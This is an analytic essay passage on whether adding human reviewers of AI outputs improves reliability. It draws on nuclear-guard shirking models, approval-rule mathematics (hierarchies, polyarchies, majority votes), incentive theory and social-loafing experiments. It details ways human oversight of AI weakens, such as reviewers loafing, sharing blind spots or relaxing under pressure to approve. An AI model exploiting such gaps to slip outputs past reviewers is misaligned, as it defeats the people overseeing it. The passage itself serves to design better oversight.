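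This was formally an all-must-approve rule with two reviewers, but neither had reliably identified the helicopters. The case shows how a second check can disappear even when neither person is lazy or decides to skip it. The second pilot's report was true, but it didn't include the type of helicopter he saw. A procedure that required him to name the type, or to say that he couldn't tell, might have exposed the missing identification.

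The shootdown is weaker evidence that redundancy backfires, because a single pilot might not have done better. With nobody to rely on, a lone pilot might have looked more carefully and recognized the helicopters, but could easily have made the same mistake. The case clearly shows that the second pilot added far less protection than the multiplication rule would predict.

### How many guards are too many?

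Sagan also gave shirking a numerical form. One guard working alone is 75% effective, and each guard who joins the force takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every member. Two guards are therefore 60% effective each, three are 45% effective, and so on. If a force of *n* guards fails only when all of them fail, and each is effective with probability *e*, the whole force is effective with probability

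1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

Two guards together are 84% effective, which is better than one. Four are 76% effective, barely better than one, and six are 0% effective because each guard's effectiveness has fallen to zero.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, changed one step of this calculation, multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard instead of subtracting 15 points. He also tried a milder multiplier of 0.95, and a third version in which guards at first make one another more effective. In that version, a lone guard at a large site is only 10% effective. Each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 1.2 until there are ten guards, and each one after that multiplies it by 0.95. The table gives the effectiveness of the whole force under each assumption.

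| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 | Bunn: grow, then decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

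With the 0.85 multiplier, effectiveness peaks near 92% at five guards and then declines slowly. Bunn's guards lose 15% of their remaining effectiveness with each added guard and never quite reach zero, whereas Sagan's lose a fixed 15 points and eventually do. Sagan's backfire still occurs on Bunn's curve, but only with many more guards. By 14 guards, the force is slightly less effective than one guard alone. Bunn says that effectiveness on this curve never collapses, which is fair for the 15 guards on his chart, but by 20 guards it is down to about 50%.

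Nobody had data showing which curve was right. Bunn thought multiplication was more plausible because many sites around the world employ large guard forces, so the people who run them evidently don't believe that guards become useless once there are six. This is a reasonable but weak argument against Sagan's exact numbers, because Sagan's complaint was that such people are too quick to trust that more guards mean more security. Both men assumed their curves, whereas a game theorist would derive one from what each guard gains by staying alert.

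Bunn proposed collecting evidence from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage, using equipment like that in laser tag. A site could run them with guard forces of different sizes. However, guards know when they are being tested and are then least likely to leave the work to others, so the tests would probably understate shirking. Bunn also gave reasons why a larger force might be less effective or more effective. Managers who need guards quickly may overwork the ones they have or train new recruits for less time. On the other hand, guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and guards in a larger force might stay and fight. Similarly, a reviewer who would hesitate to block an AI's output alone might feel more confident with a colleague who could also object.

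The disagreement matters less than it seems for a choice between one reviewer and two, because every curve in the table rises from one guard to two. Sagan's numbers support an argument against adding many safeguards, and Bunn notes that Sagan never recommended against adding guards.

George Apostolakis, an engineer who specializes in risk analysis, raised a more basic objection in *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004). He called redundancy, as Sagan discussed it, "of little relevance" to the problem, and doubted that an added guard is a redundant part at all, since one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. Under the formula above, a force succeeds if any single guard does, but one guard is unlikely to defeat a team of armed attackers, so five guards may amount to a single defense. This is a strong objection to Sagan's use of the formula for guards. It does not apply to reviewers under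 an all-must-approve rule, where one alert person can stop a harmful output alone, so Sagan's arithmetic fits AI review better than it fits the nuclear sites for which he wrote it.

In the running example, one reviewer catches 80% of the 200 harmful outputs and misses 40. If a second reviewer joins, neither shirks, and their errors are independent, only 8 get past both. If both shirk and each catches only 65%, about 25 get past, so shirking removes about half the benefit of adding the second reviewer. The whole benefit would disappear if each reviewer missed about 45% of harmful outputs, more than twice the original 20%.

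If the reviewers also tend to miss the same things, much less shirking is enough to make a second reviewer backfire. Suppose the second reviewer catches only a quarter of what gets past the first. If shirking raises the first reviewer's miss rate from 20% to about 27%, the two together miss as much as one reviewer working alone, and any further rise makes two reviewers worse than one. This combination of shirking and shared misses is the most plausible way for a second reviewer to backfire, and it doesn't require an extreme curve or a dramatic accident.

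### Testing the mechanisms in a simulation

Sagan's last mechanism was overcompensation, in which people take more risk because a safeguard makes them feel safe. He cited research finding that childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles lying around. He interpreted the decision to launch *Challenger* the same way. Guards might likewise encourage a country to open more nuclear sites.

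Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force to find out which of Sagan's three mechanisms would make security worse. In the version whose equations appear in a conference paper, two facilities need ten guards between them and have eight. Managers hire more guards whenever security seems too low, but they notice changes in security only after a delay. Without any of Sagan's mechanisms, security rises to the desired level and stays there.

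Adding guards did backfire when terrorists could infiltrate the guard force, a form of common-mode failure. A larger force gave infiltrators more openings, and supervision fell behind as the force grew. Security rose for a while, then fell before it reached the target. The managers responded by hiring still more guards, which made infiltration easier. Security recovered when they expanded their capacity for supervision along with the number of guards.

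Shirking alone did not make redundancy backfire. It wasted guards, and it made infiltration more damaging because managers had to hire more people to get the same protection. Overcompensation alone did not either. Managers opened new facilities when they felt secure, then hired guards to protect them, and security stayed near the target. In longer runs, though, the growing system became vulnerable even to terrorists who had been weak at the start.

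The result on shirking depends on an assumption much like the one Sagan and Bunn disagreed about. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that a guard's effectiveness falls to 70% when the force is 20% larger than it needs to be, to 60% when it is 50% larger, and never below 55%. He found the same overall pattern with other curves as long as they leveled off above zero, which Sagan's curve does not.

Adding guards also backfires on a smaller scale in his own numbers. Ten guards work at full effectiveness, but 12 work at 70% and are worth only 8.4, and it takes about 18 to match the original ten. The simulated managers got past this dip because they kept hiring until security recovered. An organization that adds one reviewer and then stops might remain less secure than before. The simulation shows how the mechanisms can reinforce one another, but it isn't evidence of how strong they are, because every relationship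 in it is assumed.

### Why regulators trust redundancy

Downer argues that regulators rely on the independence of backups, despite these doubts, because they need redundancy for proof as well as for safety. The multiplication rule gives them the one-in-a-billion figures that no test could. To check that the parts are independent, engineers would have to test them together and see how often they fail at the same time, which would also take impossibly long.

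People who trust the calculation can also drop other precautions. Before the 1982 flight through volcanic ash, the industry thought the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as a faulty instrument. In 1989, an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to steer. The industry had considered a triple failure impossible and had no training for it. The crew improvised by varying the power of the two remaining engines, and saved some of the passengers.

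Airliners are nonetheless very safe. Downer argues that this is because aviation regulators rely much less on these calculations than they appear to. They require each new design to closely resemble earlier ones, and they have decades of records on how those aircraft performed. Newer technologies have no such history, so their regulators must rely more directly on the calculations.

He also describes how giving a person part of the work can make a machine look more reliable than it is. The US Federal Aviation Administration judges the aircraft separately from its crew. If a pilot, rather than a computer, has to decide which engine has failed, the calculation for the aircraft leaves that decision out. This makes the plane's reliability easier to prove without necessarily making the plane safer. An organization can do the same with AI by assuming, when it assesses the system, that a competent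 person will check the outputs, without assessing how well that person checks them.

An advantage of human review over aircraft certification is that an organization can test its reviewers' combined miss rate. If two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful outputs and their errors are independent, together they should miss 4%. The organization can check this figure by giving them a few hundred outputs it already knows are harmful. It can't do this for harms so rare or new that nobody has examples of them, so for those harms the 4% figure remains an assumption.

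## The structural view: who can approve, who can block, and which errors follow

On the structural view, whether a second reviewer makes an organization more reliable depends on who can approve an output and who can block it. One working brake is enough to stop Bendor's car, and one effective guard is enough to protect the site in Sagan's formula. Reviewers of AI outputs have no such built-in rule, so the organization has to choose how their decisions combine.

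### Heimann on NASA

Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to both kinds of error, which statisticians call type I and type II. For a space shuttle, the two errors are launching one that is unfit to fly (a false approval) and holding back one that is fit (a false rejection). He then applied the theory to NASA before and after the accident.

Landau and Chisholm described NASA's cuts before *Challenger* as a loss of redundancy in general. But the effect of the cuts on each of the two kinds of error depends on whether the missing people could have stopped a launch or could have cleared one over a colleague's objection. An agency that has promised frequent flights, as NASA had, is under pressure to prefer people who can clear launches.

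NASA's formal rules already required every level to approve a launch. The contractors certified their hardware first, followed by project managers at NASA's centers, the shuttle program's managers in Houston and finally headquarters. But each level relied largely on what the level below chose to pass on, so four approvals could rest on a single examination. The engineers' warning about the seals never reached the top. After the accident, NASA set up a safety office that reported directly to the head of the agency, which gave warnings a second route upward.

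NASA's history can't show how many needless delays it takes to avoid one accident, or how many would be worth accepting to avoid one. An unsafe launch may end in a disaster that everyone sees, but nobody can be sure which postponed launches would have gone well. Organizations that review AI outputs have the same problem, since they rarely learn that an output they blocked was sound.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

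The economists Sah and Stiglitz had already worked out the mathematics in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986), which compares bureaucracies with markets. In a *hierarchy*, a lower bureau screens every project and passes only the ones it approves to a higher bureau, so both must approve. In a *polyarchy*, which resembles a market, a project that one firm rejects can still go to another, so one approval is enough.

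They call rejecting a good project a type I error and accepting a bad one a type II error. An analyst who presumed that a shuttle was unfit to fly until someone proved otherwise would reverse these labels, so describing each error in words is less confusing.

Suppose each of *n* reviewers approves a given output with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the output passes is

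- *p*ⁿ if all must approve, and
- 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ if one approval is enough.

Each formula applies twice, once to harmful outputs, where *p* is 0.2 in the running example, and once to sound ones, where *p* is 0.95. When two reviewers must both approve, 0.2² × 200 = 8 harmful outputs pass, and the reviewers block (1 − 0.95²) × 9,800, or about 956, sound ones. The table gives the results for up to three reviewers. Its last column gives the number of checks needed if reviewers work in sequence and stop as soon as the decision is certain.

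| Rule | Harmful outputs that pass, out of 200 | Sound outputs blocked, out of 9,800 | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 490 | 10,000 |
| Two, both must approve | 8 | 956 | 19,350 |
| Two, one approval suffices | 72 | 25 | 10,650 |
| Three, all must approve | 2 | 1,398 | 28,200 |
| Three, one approval suffices | 98 | 1 | 10,800 |
| Three, majority decides | 21 | 71 | 21,000 |

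Adding a second reviewer reduces the number of harmful outputs that pass from 40 to 8 if both reviewers must approve, but raises it to 72 if either can approve alone. In the second case, redundancy backfires without any of Sagan's mechanisms. Both reviewers are as careful as before and their errors are independent, but each harmful output has two chances to get through. The same rule cuts false rejections from 490 to 25, so an organization mainly worried about blocking sound outputs would call the change a success.

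It isn't always obvious which rule an organization has. Sah and Stiglitz point out that accepting everything except what both reviewers veto is equivalent to requiring only one approval. If an AI system goes ahead unless both reviewers object, a reviewer who is away or hasn't yet looked has in effect approved everything.

### The outputs on which reviewers disagree

Both two-person rules release an output that both reviewers approve and block one that both reject. They differ only when the reviewers disagree, and Sah and Stiglitz use this to explain when each rule is better. In the running example, the reviewers disagree about 995 outputs, of which 64 are harmful and 931 are sound. Requiring both approvals blocks all 995, while requiring only one releases them all. Blocking them is better if releasing a harmful output is more than about 14.5 times as bad as blocking a sound one.

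In general, if a share *h* of outputs is harmful, each reviewer misses a share *m* of the harmful ones and rejects a share *r* of the sound ones, a false approval costs *A* and a false rejection costs *B*, the all-must-approve rule is better when

*h* × *m* × (1 − *m*) × *A* > (1 − *h*) × *r* × (1 − *r*) × *B*.

Whether to block split verdicts depends heavily on the share of outputs that are harmful. If 20% were harmful instead of 2%, blocking would be worthwhile as soon as a false approval was 1.2 times as bad as a false rejection. If only one output in 1,000 were harmful, a false approval would have to be about 300 times as bad. A rule that every reviewer must approve can therefore become too strict as the AI system improves, even if the reviewers and the harm from a bad output stay the same.

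A single reviewer's results lie exactly halfway between those of the two rules, since 40 is midway between 8 and 72, and 490 is midway between 956 and 25 before rounding. If checks cost nothing, one of the two-person rules is therefore always at least as good as a single reviewer, but an organization could still pick the wrong rule and do worse than with one reviewer.

### Letting the majority decide

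Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees that approve a project when at least *k* of their *n* members do. The chance of approval is the sum of

C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

for every *j* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people out of *n*. Setting *k* to *n* gives the hierarchy's formula, and setting it to 1 gives the polyarchy's.

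A majority of three makes fewer errors of both kinds than one reviewer, because at least two people have to make the same mistake. It lets 21 harmful outputs through instead of 40, and blocks 71 sound ones instead of 490. The trade-off between the two errors is strict only when the number of reviewers stays the same. Adding people can reduce both if the organization also chooses the rule well.

Sah and Stiglitz found that majority rule is best when each member is equally likely to make either error and accepting every project without review would break even on average. More approvals should be required when more of the projects are bad or the bad ones do more damage. For the three reviewers in the running example, majority rule is best when a false approval does between about 0.9 and 69 times as much harm as a false rejection. Above that range, all three should have to approve, and below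 it, one approval should be enough.

If errors are independent, larger groups do better still. A majority of five would let through about 12 harmful outputs and block about 11 sound ones. With enough reviewers, errors of both kinds would practically disappear, provided the required share of approvals was between 20% and 95%. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that organizations remain fallible because evaluation is costly. That conclusion assumes independent errors, because a hundred reviewers who all believe the same persuasive output will approve it under any of these rules.

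### What the best rule costs

In the earlier calculation, each check cost $2, and a second reviewer was worth having if a harmful output did more than about $584 of damage. That figure did not include the cost of blocking sound outputs. If each blocked sound output costs $20, the second reviewer's power to block is worth having only if a harmful output does more than about $875 of damage. The table compares all the rules above, and no review, using the same costs.

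| Damage from each harmful output that passes | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|
| Under $170 | No review |
| $170 to $250 | Two reviewers, one approval suffices |
| $250 to $710 | One reviewer |
| $710 to $1,125 | Three reviewers, majority decides |
| $1,125 to $4,150 | Two reviewers, both must approve |
| Over $4,150 | Three reviewers, all must approve |

As the damage from a harmful output increases, the cheapest arrangement goes from two reviewers to one, then to three, back to two, and to three again. With appeals, the second reviewer reads only the 650 outputs that the first rejected, so at low stakes the sound outputs saved can be worth more than the extra reviewing. At higher stakes, a majority of three needs only about 1,650 more checks than two reviewers who must both approve, because the third reads only the outputs on which the first two disagree. The majority blocks 885 fewer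 sound outputs but lets through 13 more harmful ones.

The exact boundaries depend on the invented prices and miss rates. An organization would have to recalculate the boundaries using real figures, and would probably find it hard to put a price on either error.

### Evidence from mutual funds

Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, made the first large-sample test of this theory, using more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. He used published descriptions of the funds' management from Morningstar, an investment research firm, to work out how many managers had to agree before a fund bought a stock. A fund made an error of commission (a false approval) if it bought a stock that turned out badly, and an error of omission (a false rejection) if it passed over one that did well.

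As the theory predicts, funds that required more agreement approved fewer stocks and made fewer errors of commission but more errors of omission. Csaszar notes that office politics or a tendency to follow the first speaker could have outweighed the effect of the voting rule. Any effect of structure should also be hard to detect because stock returns are so close to random.

The study supports the direction of the effects. It is much weaker evidence for their size in the running example, because stricter rules can reduce purchases even if fund managers' errors aren't fully independent. Funds also choose their own structures, so cautious firms may both require more agreement and hire more cautious people. The study's method may be its most useful feature for AI review, because it counted the good stocks that funds failed to buy. An organization that examines only the outputs it released will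 see the benefit of an extra reviewer who can block, but it will miss most of the harm because it won't see the good outputs that the reviewer blocked.

### Mixed structures

Real organizations combine these rules. *Design of Decision-Making Organizations* (Christensen and Knudsen 2010) presents a method for analyzing the range of structures between a hierarchy and a polyarchy, and proves which arrangement of a given number of fallible people makes the organization most reliable. The method is meant for the complicated hybrids found in banks, purchasing departments and military intelligence, and the paper illustrates it with a bank.

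Small changes to a hybrid's rules can greatly change how many errors it makes. Suppose an organization has two reviewers who must both approve, then adds a third to hear appeals because too many sound outputs are blocked. If the third reviewer can release anything that either of the others rejected, only about 48 sound outputs stay blocked, but 46 harmful ones get through, more than the 40 that a single reviewer would have missed. If the third reviewer can hear appeals only when the first two disagreed, the process becomes a majority vote, which lets 21 harmful outputs through and blocks 71 sound ones. The whole difference comes from outputs that both of the first two reviewers rejected. About 128 of these are harmful and only about 25 are sound, so they are poor candidates for appeal.

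The structure also determines how much harm a weak reviewer can do. *How Decisions Can Be Organized* (2013) examines where inexperienced decision makers hurt an organization least. If harmful outputs are the main concern and everyone else keeps working as before, trainees can do more damage on an appeals desk, where they can release what others have blocked, than as an extra check before release.

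A hybrid can beat all the simple rules, though sometimes only slightly. In one example, the first reviewer has an absolute veto and a third can overrule the second. This lets about 14 harmful outputs through and blocks about 513 sound ones. At the prices above, it is the cheapest choice when a harmful output does between about $1,020 and $1,230 of damage, but it never saves much more than 1% of the total cost. Sah and Stiglitz suggest that simple organizations may be common because they cope better when conditions change. Since miss rates are so uncertain, that seems a good reason not to design a complicated process to save 1%.

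### Reviewers who adjust to the rule

So far, each reviewer has been assumed to miss 20% of harmful outputs and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones, whatever the approval rule. Sah and Stiglitz show that sensible reviewers would change their standards to suit the rule. In a hierarchy, the lower bureau knows that someone will recheck whatever it approves, and the higher bureau knows that everything it sees has already passed one check, so both can approve more readily. Firms in a polyarchy have reason to be stricter, because nobody will recheck their approvals and another firm has already rejected some of the projects they see.

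Reviewers who make this adjustment read just as carefully and change only their threshold for objecting, so they aren't shirking. The adjustment can help. Suppose the evidence about each output follows a bell curve, as in the standard version of signal detection theory, and both reviewers in an all-must-approve process raise their thresholds until each rejects only 2.5% of sound outputs. Each then misses about 30% of harmful ones. Together they approve about 18 harmful outputs and block about 484 sound ones. Compared with one reviewer using the original threshold, they reduce false approvals by more than half with no increase in false rejections.

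Adjusting standards can also change which rule works better. With fixed standards, a larger share of bad projects favors the hierarchy. But in one example from Sah and Stiglitz, where a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, the polyarchy does better when most projects are bad, provided everyone sets the best standard for their position. Its firms guard against bad projects by becoming very strict, and a good project that one firm rejects still gets a second chance. An organization choosing a rule for AI outputs should therefore decide at the same time how sure a reviewer must be before approving. Two reviewers who can each release an output alone, but approve only when nearly certain, may stop more harmful outputs than two lenient reviewers who must both approve.

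### Airport screening

H. George Frederickson and Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers who had studied aircraft carriers, examined airport security after the September 11 attacks. Screening is a useful example because almost all passengers are harmless and both errors are easy to picture. Staff may let a dangerous passenger board or stop a harmless one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one passenger in a million is dangerous, and every passenger must pass three checks that each wrongly stop 1% of harmless people. For every dangerous passenger, staff will stop nearly 30,000 harmless ones. If those people all missed their flights, no airport could operate this way. In practice, a stop usually leads to a bag search or a pat-down, and an officer then lets the passenger go on after a few minutes. If two checks each miss 20% of dangerous passengers, requiring a person to pass both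 is worthwhile when a missed attacker is more than about 62,000 times as harmful as a needless stop. That threshold is far easier to meet when a needless stop causes a short delay instead of a missed flight.

The second search makes the strict rule practical, but it also adds a one-approval rule, under which a single officer who has done thousands of searches that found nothing can cancel the alarm an earlier check raised. An AI review process with an appeals stage has the same weakness, so the people who hear appeals need at least as much attention as the people who raise objections.

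Airport checks also differ from identical reviewers because each looks for something different. An X-ray of a bag won't reveal a weapon under a coat, so counting every check as an independent chance to catch that weapon would greatly exaggerate the protection. Similarly, if one AI reviewer checks facts and another checks for rude language, each kind of mistake gets only one check.

### Queues, delay and pressure to approve

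The formulas cover final decisions but not how long people wait for them. Queues grow sharply as reviewers near full capacity. In the standard model of a queue with one server, where work arrives at random, the average output waits four times the average review time when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 19 times the average review time when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. An organization that adds a second required approval without hiring anyone may therefore cause far longer delays than the number of extra checks suggests.

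The order of review also affects delay and workload. Sah and Stiglitz note that a committee whose members evaluate projects at the same time has the shortest delay but makes the most evaluations. A hierarchy saves work by not forwarding rejected projects, but every project it accepts must wait at every level. A polyarchy usually falls between them on delay. In the running example, 9,350 outputs can go out after a single check if one approval is enough, but none can if both reviewers must approve.

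Blocked outputs also create work, because somebody has to rewrite them, argue for their release or explain the delay to a customer. When two reviewers must both approve each output, they block about 1,148, of which 956 are sound, so more than four in five of the objections their colleagues hear about are mistaken. The 192 harmful outputs they stop cause no comparable complaints, because harm that never happened is hard to notice. Reviewers therefore have good reason to object less often, and their managers may encourage it.

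Suppose the pressure continues until each reviewer rejects only 1% of sound outputs. On the same bell-curve assumption, each then misses about 44% of harmful ones, and the two together let through about 38, almost as many as the 40 that one reviewer missed under the original standard. This happens even though the process still requires two approvals and both people still read every output they receive. The organization hired the second reviewer to catch more harmful outputs, but the main improvement is that the process blocks about 195 sound outputs instead of 490.

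## The incentive view: why people who share a checking task may check less

In the last calculation, two reviewers objected too rarely but still read every output they received. Economists who study incentives would not assume that reviewers read everything. Careful reading takes effort, and how much effort each reviewer chooses to make may depend on who else is checking. Economists use models of this choice to try to derive the kind of shirking curve that Sagan and Bunn assumed.

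### Sharing the reward for joint work

The theory begins with *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), by the economist Bengt Holmström. *Moral hazard* is the temptation to take less care when other people bear part of the loss. In Holmström's model, team members can see what the team produced but not how hard anyone else worked, so each person's pay has to depend on the total.

Suppose *n* people share their output equally, and the output is the sum of their efforts. Each person's payoff is their share of the output minus *e*²/2 for the burden of their own effort, *e*. Someone who works alone keeps the whole output, so their payoff is *e* − *e*²/2, which is largest when *e* is 1. In a team, one more unit of effort still adds one unit of output, but the person who made the effort receives only 1/*n* of it. Each member therefore stops at an effort of 1/*n*. The *n* efforts add up to 1, so a team of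 ten produces as much as one person alone.

If both people in a team of two worked as hard as a lone worker, each would get a benefit of 0.5 after accounting for effort. When each chooses the effort that is best for themselves, each gets only 0.375. Both would prefer the first result, but if both were working that hard, either could gain by working less.

The exact match between one person and ten depends on the formula for the cost of effort. If effort cost *e*³/3 instead, four people would produce twice as much as one, but half as much as four lone workers. Holmström's general result is that no way of dividing the whole output among the members gets everyone to make the best effort. *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes by Border (2004), explains why. If output falls because one person slacked, nobody knows whom to blame, so everyone's pay has to fall by enough to have deterred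 that person. The team's total pay must then fall about *n* times as much as its output, but a team that always divides up exactly what it produces can cut total pay only by as much as output fell.

An employer can get around this by holding back some of the money. In the team of two, the employer could pay each person 0.6 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. The bonus covers the 0.5 that full effort costs, and anyone who slacks loses it. But a member who expects the other to do nothing will also do nothing, because reaching the target alone would cost 2. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that contracts of this kind do not generally work when people dislike risk. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that small teams can write better incentive contracts than large ones.

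Reviewers of AI output share credit and blame, though seldom money. If three people approve a harmful reply to a patient and the hospital blames them equally, each bears a third of the blame a lone reviewer would. A bonus for meeting a target would be hard to run because the hospital doesn't know how many harmful replies got through. The incentive model also fits reviewers imperfectly because it adds up everyone's efforts, while two reviewers who spot the same wrong dose have stopped only one error.

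### When one check is enough

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analyzed a game in which one person's effort is enough for everybody. He linked the game to what the psychologists Darley and Latané had called diffusion of responsibility, in which bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others present could help instead.

Suppose that *n* reviewers must all approve an output, and that a reviewer who doesn't check it approves it anyway. A check always finds any harm. Each reviewer would lose *b*, on average, if nobody checked the output. The effort of checking is as bad for the reviewer as losing *c*, which is less than *b*, so a lone reviewer always checks.

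With two or more reviewers, each would rather that somebody else did it. If they cannot agree on who, and all behave alike, each skips the check with some probability *q*. This can last only if checking and skipping are equally attractive, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better choice. A reviewer who checks pays *c*. One who skips loses *b* if all the others skip too, which happens with probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹. Setting *c* equal to *b* × *q*ⁿ⁻¹ gives

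*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)),

and the chance that nobody checks, *q*ⁿ, is

(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If a check costs a tenth of what is at stake, a lone reviewer always checks. The chance that nobody checks is 1% with two reviewers, 3.2% with three and 5.6% with five, and it approaches 10% as the group grows. Ten reviewers together make only about 2.3 checks per output on average. Diekmann points out that this outcome is also poor for the reviewers. Each expects to lose exactly *c*, the same as someone who always checks, so they gain nothing from having colleagues.

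This is the clearest argument that extra reviewers can make an organization less reliable, but it relies on the strong assumptions that reviewers are identical, cannot talk to one another, and care only about the result and their own effort. The same game has other stable outcomes in which one person always checks and the rest never do, and people who work together for months may well settle into one of these. *Let George Do It* observes that large groups that have overcome the problem are not hard to find, and Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke cite studies in which bigger groups did better.

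### Checks that sometimes fail

The most important assumption here is that a check never fails. If so, a second check adds nothing, and each reviewer has the strongest possible incentive to skip it. But the reviewers in the running example miss 20% of harmful outputs even when they check, so a second check can catch some of what the first misses. If both reviewers check and their errors are independent, each prevents an extra 16% of the possible loss (80% of the 20% that the other misses). When a check costs only 10% of the possible loss, both will keep checking.

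The table shows how many of the 200 harmful outputs get through with larger groups, using the same reasoning, when all reviewers must approve.

| Reviewers | Perfect checks, cost 10% of the loss | Checks miss 20%, cost 10% of the loss | Checks miss 20%, cost 30% of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 46 |
| 5 | 11 | 15 | 59 |
| 10 | 15 | 20 | 67 |

When checks are fallible and take little effort, the second reviewer is as useful as Landau would have expected, and the third does slightly more harm than good. Ten reviewers still let through half as many harmful outputs as one. When fallible checks take a lot of effort, two reviewers are still better than one, but three are worse. So free-riding by itself is a weak argument against a second reviewer and a much stronger one against a third or a fifth.

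Which column applies depends on how much the reviewer personally cares about a harmful release. The expected loss from skipping a check is smaller than it looks, because most outputs are sound. If 2% of outputs are harmful, the effort of a check equals 10% of the expected loss only when each harmful release hurts the reviewer 500 times as much as a single check does. A nurse who will meet the patient may well care that much, but a contractor who checks hundreds of outputs an hour for a company they will never visit probably doesn't. Improving the AI system makes the problem worse, because each check then prevents less harm but takes as much effort as before.

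### Friendly agencies and inattentive jurors

Landau and his followers mostly took each agency's behavior as given. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, instead modeled agencies that choose how much effort to put in or which policy to pursue. In the model, a politician decides how many agencies to assign to a task, and the agencies may disagree with the politician about policy.

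In Ting's model, redundancy can help the politician when the agencies want something different from what she wants. It helps less if even one agency has views close to hers, and several agencies may then achieve less than that agency would alone. A sympathetic agency working alone knows that the job depends on it, but if others share the job, it can leave some of the effort to them, as in Diekmann's game. Redundancy may also be unnecessary if the politician can take the job away from an agency that does it badly.

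By Ting's reasoning, a hospital's most conscientious reviewer of AI-drafted replies is the one most likely to check less when others share the task, even though the hospital might want to surround her with reviewers like her. Extra reviewers would be more useful where the existing ones mainly want to clear the queue. This reasoning applies only partly to reviewers, because Ting's agencies disagree about what the policy should be, whereas most reviewers agree that a wrong dose is wrong and differ in how much effort they will make to find one.

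In *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem* (2003), Mukhopadhaya assumed that paying attention to a trial takes effort. Each juror in a larger jury has less reason to listen because one vote is less likely to affect the verdict, so a larger jury can reach worse verdicts than a smaller one. In *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (2004), Persico studied which voting rule gives committee members the best reason to inform themselves. He found that requiring unanimity to change the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough.

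In the running example, suppose three reviewers must all approve an output and the other two are both checking. The third reviewer's verdict on a harmful output matters only if both of the others missed the harm, which happens 4% of the time. If a majority decides, it matters whenever the other two disagree, which happens 32% of the time. Careful reading by each reviewer therefore changes the result eight times as often under majority rule. Under the strict rule too, a third check is needed more often when the reviewers are less accurate.

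The strict rule can still be better. If a check costs 10% of the expected loss, three reviewers who must all approve let through about 9 harmful outputs, even though they sometimes skip checks, while majority rule lets through 21 even if all three always check. If a check costs 25%, the strict rule lets through about 35 and majority rule, with all three checking, still lets through 21. But under majority rule, once two of the three have stopped checking, the third has no reason to check either, because a lone objection can't block anything.

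### Experiments in a simulated control room

Psychologists call the behavior in these models *social loafing*, which means working less hard on a task in a team than alone. Several experiments have looked for it among people who share the job of checking a machine. The early ones used simulated control systems, long before anyone reviewed the output of a language model, but the participants' task was similar. A machine that was nearly always right proposed an action, and a person could look at the underlying data before accepting it.

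According to *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, a 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues found that two people who monitored a system together made as many errors as one. That study didn't measure how much anyone checked, but a 2007 study by Domeinski and colleagues did. Participants who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same process checked it less often than those who thought they were alone, and ran a higher risk of missing a failure. However, those who worked alone checked almost everything, which left pairs little room to do better.

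Cymek and colleagues repeated the test in 2016 with 36 participants, nearly all students. Each ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes, ordering supplies, changing coolant and monitoring an automated system that reported on the plant's reaction chambers. To verify a report, they had to click on two readings. Half worked alone. The others were told that the person at the next desk was monitoring the same system, and that only the team's result would count.

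People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 reports (78%), while people with a partner checked 85 (59%). This drop of 19 percentage points is slightly larger than the 15 that Sagan had assumed for a second guard. Pairs checked 125 reports between them, counting each report that either or both partners checked, but the difference from the 112 checked by people working alone was not statistically significant. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing had canceled the benefit of the second person.

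That conclusion is too strong. In so small a sample, a real gain of 13 reports could easily fail to reach significance, and the pairs did cover 87% of the reports. But the experiment clearly shows a large loss compared with what the multiplication rule predicts. If two people had each still checked 78% of the reports independently, they would have covered about 95%. The pairs' lead over solo workers also almost vanished after the first few minutes, because people working alone checked slightly more over time and people with a partner checked slightly less. That is a bad sign for pairs who do such work all day. The machine never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many errors they missed.

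Cymek's next study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), did include failures and added a third group. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. Other participants also shared the monitoring but expected individual feedback afterwards. Each checked about as much and found about as many failures as a person working alone, and as teams they did better.

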